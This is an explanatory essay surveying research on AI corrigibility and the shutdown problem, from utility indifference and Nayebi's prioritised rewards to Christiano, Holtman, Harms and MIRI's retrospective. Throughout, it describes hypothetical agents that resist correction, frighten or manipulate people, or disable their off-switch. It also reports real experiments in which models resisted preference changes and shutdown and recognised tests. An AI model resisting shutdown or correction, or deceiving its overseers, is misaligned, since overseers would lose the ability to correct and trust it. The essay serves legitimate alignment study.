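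Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. They deliberately give up the third desideratum, that an AI should have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. Their AI behaves well only while useful work is its best way to get shut down. If finishing a job gives it a 90% chance of shutdown and frightening people gives it a 95% chance, it will frighten them.

This agent would repair a corroded shutdown wire at once, because it wants to be shut down. It would have no reason to test the cooling pump, because the explosion would come after it had shut down. It also would not care whether its cranes stopped, unless its goal defined shutdown to include them. It would have no use for machines that carry on its work, but it could have a use for machines that help it reach the button.

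### Putting obedience first

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes replacing the single reward with five separate terms. In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact on the world, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower term makes up for violating a higher one. For example, if the task is worth at most 1 and disobeying an order loses 100, the agent obeys however well the task is going.

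Nayebi's design is the only one of these that directly rewards maintaining the shutdown switch. The agent loses more by letting its switch decay than it could ever gain from its task, and because the weights are finite, it doesn't keep testing the switch forever. The chatbot's small reward for flattery can't outweigh a loss on the truthfulness term. For subagents, Nayebi relies on the bound already described for agents that copy themselves.

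These terms are hard to get right. Thornley argues that a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown is hard to train because it depends on complicated human preferences. An agent may avoid shutdown by satisfying its user but not by manipulating them, and Nayebi's terms for truthfulness and access to the switch have to draw the same line. Mistakes in these terms matter more than mistakes in the task reward, because the agent will sacrifice its whole task to satisfy a faulty term that ranks above it. If the truthfulness term checks only whether each statement is true, an agent can reassure its programmers with carefully selected true statements without violating the term.

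## What did researchers conclude about corrigibility from these failures?

Soares and colleagues thought it possible that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would meet all five desiderata. They also took their failure to solve the shutdown problem as a sign that nobody understood how an agent would have to reason in order to accept correction. In their view, a method that can't produce corrigible agents should be abandoned for that reason alone.

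The researchers also said that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation, though they couldn't say what should replace it. Researchers still disagree about whether the lessons from these failures apply to capable agents in general or only to agents that maximise a utility function.

### An agent that knows it may be flawed

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that understands it may be flawed, but they were not close to formalising this. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes such an agent as seeing itself the way its programmers do, as an incomplete design that may contain errors. If its calculations gave some action an enormous expected utility, it would suspect the calculations and consult the programmers before acting.

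Ordinary uncertainty about the utility function doesn't produce this attitude. In an example from the 2015 paper, designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and assume they can voice their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists attempts to stop it drugging them. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

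Arbital adds that an agent whose goal depends on facts about its programmers may take the programmers apart to learn those facts. For example, suppose the robot in the earlier off-switch game could scan the person's brain and learn for certain whether its plan was good. Acting on the scan would be worth 6, the same as leaving the decision to a person who never errs, while leaving it to a person who errs 10% of the time would be worth only 5. The robot would therefore scan the brain and then have no further use for the switch. If its method of reading a goal from a brain was wrong, the person could no longer correct it.

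A reader of the entry asked whether the agent would take only small steps if it expected most outcomes to be terrible. It probably would, but only until it had learned enough to be confident.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, objected that utility indifference does nothing to create intellectual humility and treats only "some of the symptoms" of its absence. In a comment on Arbital's entry about the method, he wrote that people study corrigibility because they suspect it would follow from such humility, which nobody yet knows how to model. He thought it would be more natural to give an agent a sound way of handling uncertainty about values, or to have it adopt its users' preferences about when it should shut down. He expected either approach to work if researchers solved the rest of the problem of controlling AI.

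Christiano (2017) developed the idea of adopting people's preferences in a post also called *Corrigibility*. His agent tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences, which include staying in control and knowing what the agent is doing. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to, without any "delicately balanced incentives". It would presumably also test the cooling pump and warn the operators about the overheating reactor, since it could predict that they would want this without a very accurate model of them.

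Christiano also argues that small errors in such an agent tend to shrink. Even if it slightly misunderstands its overseer's preferences, it knows that the overseer would want the mistake corrected, so it tries to build successors that understand those preferences better. He calls this a broad "basin of attraction".

This argument depends on the agent remaining humble. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* says that designers must guarantee in advance that the agent will still understand that it may be flawed after it has learned more and tried to fix its own thinking. The post compares this with rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whichever rules have the best consequences. Someone who follows a rule for that reason will be tempted to break it whenever breaking it would do more good.

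In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong objects that beyond a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what people value, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. For example, whether a persuasive report informs its readers or manipulates them depends partly on what they would want to know. Christiano thinks it is fairly easy to predict whether an overseer would object to being misled, and certainly easier than devising the deception. He concedes that an agent that has learned to be corrigible could still fail in unfamiliar situations, and that its corrigibility would not protect against such failures.

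Arbital argues for keeping specific safeguards, such as a suspend button, even in an agent that had learned a general principle of deferring to people, because nobody could test thoroughly whether the principle would survive a large increase in the agent's intelligence. Work on the symptoms could therefore still be useful even if Christiano is right about their cause.

### Holtman's two kinds of corrigibility

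In an online discussion of the car-factory paper, Holtman argued that researchers were using "corrigibility" for two different properties. An agent is "button-corrigible" if people can change its goal through a special act, such as pressing a button, and it has no motive to influence whether they do. An agent has "preference-learner-corrigibility" if it learns what people want and lets later feedback override earlier instructions. Soares and colleagues studied button-corrigibility, and Christiano wrote about preference-learner-corrigibility.

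Holtman's main worry about a learner like Christiano's is that it might find people much easier to predict once they are all addicted to some extreme drug, not that it would predict them badly. A button would let people stop this if the agent had no motive to keep them from pressing it. Holtman therefore regards this lack of motive and Christiano's kind of corrigibility as independent layers of safety, and considers the first achievable with designs like his own.

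Indifference also limits what the agent learns. If Holtman's agent notices that people plan to press its shutdown button, it has no reason to find out why, because it gains nothing by stopping them. Holtman accepts that this is, in a sense, the opposite of learning.

Holtman was answering a researcher who objected that an agent indifferent to its button could still influence people in other ways that raise its reward. This researcher preferred an agent that cares only about its reward within the current training episode. Holtman agreed about the influence and gave the example of an agent that starts a hobby club for building petrol engines, which would go into petrol cars. But he said the button exists so that people can stop harmful influence once they have identified it. He also doubted that designers could ensure that every successor of a short-sighted agent would be equally short-sighted.

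This defence relies on people noticing the harm, so Carey and Everitt make control depend on human vigilance as well as the agent's obedience. Their standard is based on what happens, whereas Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition requires that a corrigible agent not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers. An agent that misleads its operators by accident can therefore satisfy the 2015 definition and still destroy their vigilance. Obedience also doesn't guarantee the motive that Christiano wants, since an agent might shut down only because it expects to lose a fight.

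### Yudkowsky and Soares look back

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the problem in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe MIRI workshops where mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, tried to devise an agent that would let people switch its goal. Nobody found a really good idea. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the workshops didn't exhaust the subject, since far more effort has gone into string theory.

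Researchers concluded that it is hard to damage an AI's ability to steer towards its goal in just one place, just as it is hard to damage its beliefs that way. For example, in the case of the coin and the arm, one distorted assumption leads the indifferent agent to treat a working arm as a guarantee that the coin lands heads.

*"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, another part of the supplement, argues that the kind of thinking that finds a way around a technical obstacle also finds a way around a programmer's safeguard. It predicts that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible would probably spoil one of the two. It adds that corrigibility may matter to researchers many decades from now but isn't a realistic possibility with today's methods.

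The researchers also explain why a formal solution matters to anyone who trains AI systems. They think people who train AI to be corrigible lack a general concept of corrigibility, which makes it hard to choose training examples or test whether a system has learned it. They compare this to teaching addition while knowing only that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16.

Raemon, who worked on the book's website, reprinted this material in September 2025 as *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. Raemon recalled that an earlier draft said the intuitions gained from this work were the real reason for MIRI's strong confidence that the problem is hard. Several readers thought these intuitions were a weak basis for such confidence. One said that if corrigibility research justified that confidence, there would be about twenty papers like the 2015 one, each weakening the assumptions and recording how to escape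 the resulting impossibility proofs. Thornley, Audere, and Benavoli and colleagues have since done some of this work, and their theorems identify conditions that designers might drop.

### A reader rediscovers utility indifference

Another reader took the account of the workshops as a challenge, quickly thought of a solution, and then learned it was close to Armstrong's. In the reader's example, Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. Pressing it also triggers a payment that makes up for any difference between the expected journey times to the two places from where Bob is at that moment.

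If it is an hour before midnight and Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he would earn £40 at the bridge and £30 at the cathedral. The payment is therefore £10, and he gets £40 either way. As in Armstrong's 2015 version and Holtman's design, the payment is set when the button is pressed, so Bob has no incentive to manage the news.

The reader says that this fully solves the narrow problem of switching goals without giving the AI a reason to control the switch, and wonders why the book treats it as open. But the reader also notes that Bob won't spend even a second on a route that passes near both places, which is shutdown neglect. Suppose Bob could spend one minute collecting a key, without which the walk to the cathedral would take an hour. If he skips the key and Alice presses the button, he arrives at midnight and earns nothing there, but the payment rises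 to £40. He therefore skips the key and reaches the cathedral half an hour later than he could have.

Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted an AI that would preserve the code for switching its goals and install the same shutdown button in any machine it built. Nayebi (2026) concludes that utility indifference and the other existing proposals only partly meet the requirements for corrigibility.

### Making corrigibility the only goal

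Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks earlier work went wrong by trying to add corrigibility to some other goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he proposes an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. It would obey the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways and report anything that might be going wrong. For example, it would work on a cure for cancer only because those people asked it to.

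If the agent had no separate normal utility (U_N) to lose by maintaining its shutdown mechanism, the fourth and fifth desiderata would no longer conflict. Designers would still have to decide how the agent should weigh staying correctable against the work people have asked for.

One commenter on the reprinted post said that Harms's work discredits most of MIRI's confidence, since an AI whose only goal is corrigibility has no goal that conflicts with correction. Another replied that designers couldn't tell whether they had succeeded, because an AI with a different final goal would also act corrigible during tests to serve that goal.

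Harms takes a position between them. He thinks it may be possible to build a corrigible agent without a major theoretical breakthrough, but he wouldn't bet his career on it, much less the world. Some theoretical arguments suggest that a nearly corrigible agent would become more corrigible, while others suggest it would become less so. He doesn't know which tendency is stronger and thinks researchers would have to run tests to find out. He considers those tests so risky that he would rather nobody built superintelligence at all.

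### Do results about ideal maximisers apply to other agents?

Harms keeps the framework of utility maximisation and says his proposal is compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, called VNM rationality a "dead-end" in the replies to Raemon's post. He argues that the VNM axioms describe people, companies, states and language models badly. Evolution has optimised animals for a very long time without making them ideal maximisers, partly because calculation uses energy, which the theorem ignores. Kulveit prefers theories that account for the resources an agent uses to think.

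Defenders of the theorem replied that it is the best available account of rational agents and has been as useful in economics as Newton's theory of gravity has been in physics. A critic answered that physicists know when Newton's theory fails, but nobody has a comparable rule for when an intelligent agent will behave like an ideal maximiser.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AI systems to have utility functions that programmers can read and edit. They compare their puzzle to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere rolling down a frictionless slope, where anyone who can't solve the exercise will have even more trouble with a real slope. The comparison holds if the simplifications make the problem easier, but some of them may make it harder. Thornley's Second Theorem assumes that the agent has complete preferences, and as Wentworth argued, the behaviour people want from the agent rules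 out complete preferences. Gaps in the agent's preferences may be what allows it to leave its shutdown button alone.

The usual answer is that capable agents won't keep such gaps in their preferences. In the replies, one commenter said that an AI able to invent important new technology would tend to modify itself until nobody could exploit its preferences for money. Another thought that designers could train an agent not to complete its preferences, and should want to, because an agent asked to build a website shouldn't also have plans for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, even if its stop button works.

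Some critics of MIRI's pessimism doubt that the theorem is the real issue. One had never seen a convincing case that not minding exploitation would be enough to make a capable model corrigible. Another cited *Corrigibility Transformation* as progress with reward-maximising agents. That paper treats shutdown as a special case of changing an agent's goal. It also treats changing the goal as a special case of shutdown, since giving an agent a new goal is like shutting it down and starting a different one.

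In a comment on *Why corrigibility matters if it matters at all*, a reader calls corrigibility an academic puzzle. Adults can shape toddlers' values because the mechanisms involved operate below the level of the child's reasoning, and the reader expects the same to be true of AI. This is a fair description of how training works now, but it is less reassuring about an agent that understands its own training and can interfere with it.

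Commenters on Raemon's post also argue over whether existing language models already show the predicted resistance. Yudkowsky and Soares say that researchers in the 2000s expected behaviour like that of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that resisted changes to its preferences in a 2024 experiment. One commenter accused MIRI of counting such results as confirmation while dismissing contrary ones. The researchers who ran the Claude experiment had suggested that less capable models lacked the ability to behave this way, but a follow-up study found that ability explained little of the difference between models. The commenter also cited the later finding that clearer instructions eliminated resistance in shutdown tests.

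An employee of Palisade Research, the organisation behind those shutdown tests, replied that confusion doesn't fully explain the results. Some models resisted shutdown even when told explicitly which instruction took priority, and resistance increased when the instructions came from the developer instead of the user. Another commenter argued that models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in an obviously artificial one is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

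The reader who asked for twenty papers expects the problem to grow gradually. Suppose that each time the length of task an AI can handle doubles, the training needed to keep it corrigible also doubles, while total training grows by half. After ten doublings, corrigibility's share of training would be (2/1.5)^10, or about 18 times, as large as it is now. The reader thinks this is feasible because the current share is small. A 1% share would rise to 18%, but a 3% share would rise to more than half. The reader also gives at least a 15% chance that corrigibility will have become much worse by the time AI can multiply the size of the economy by ten.
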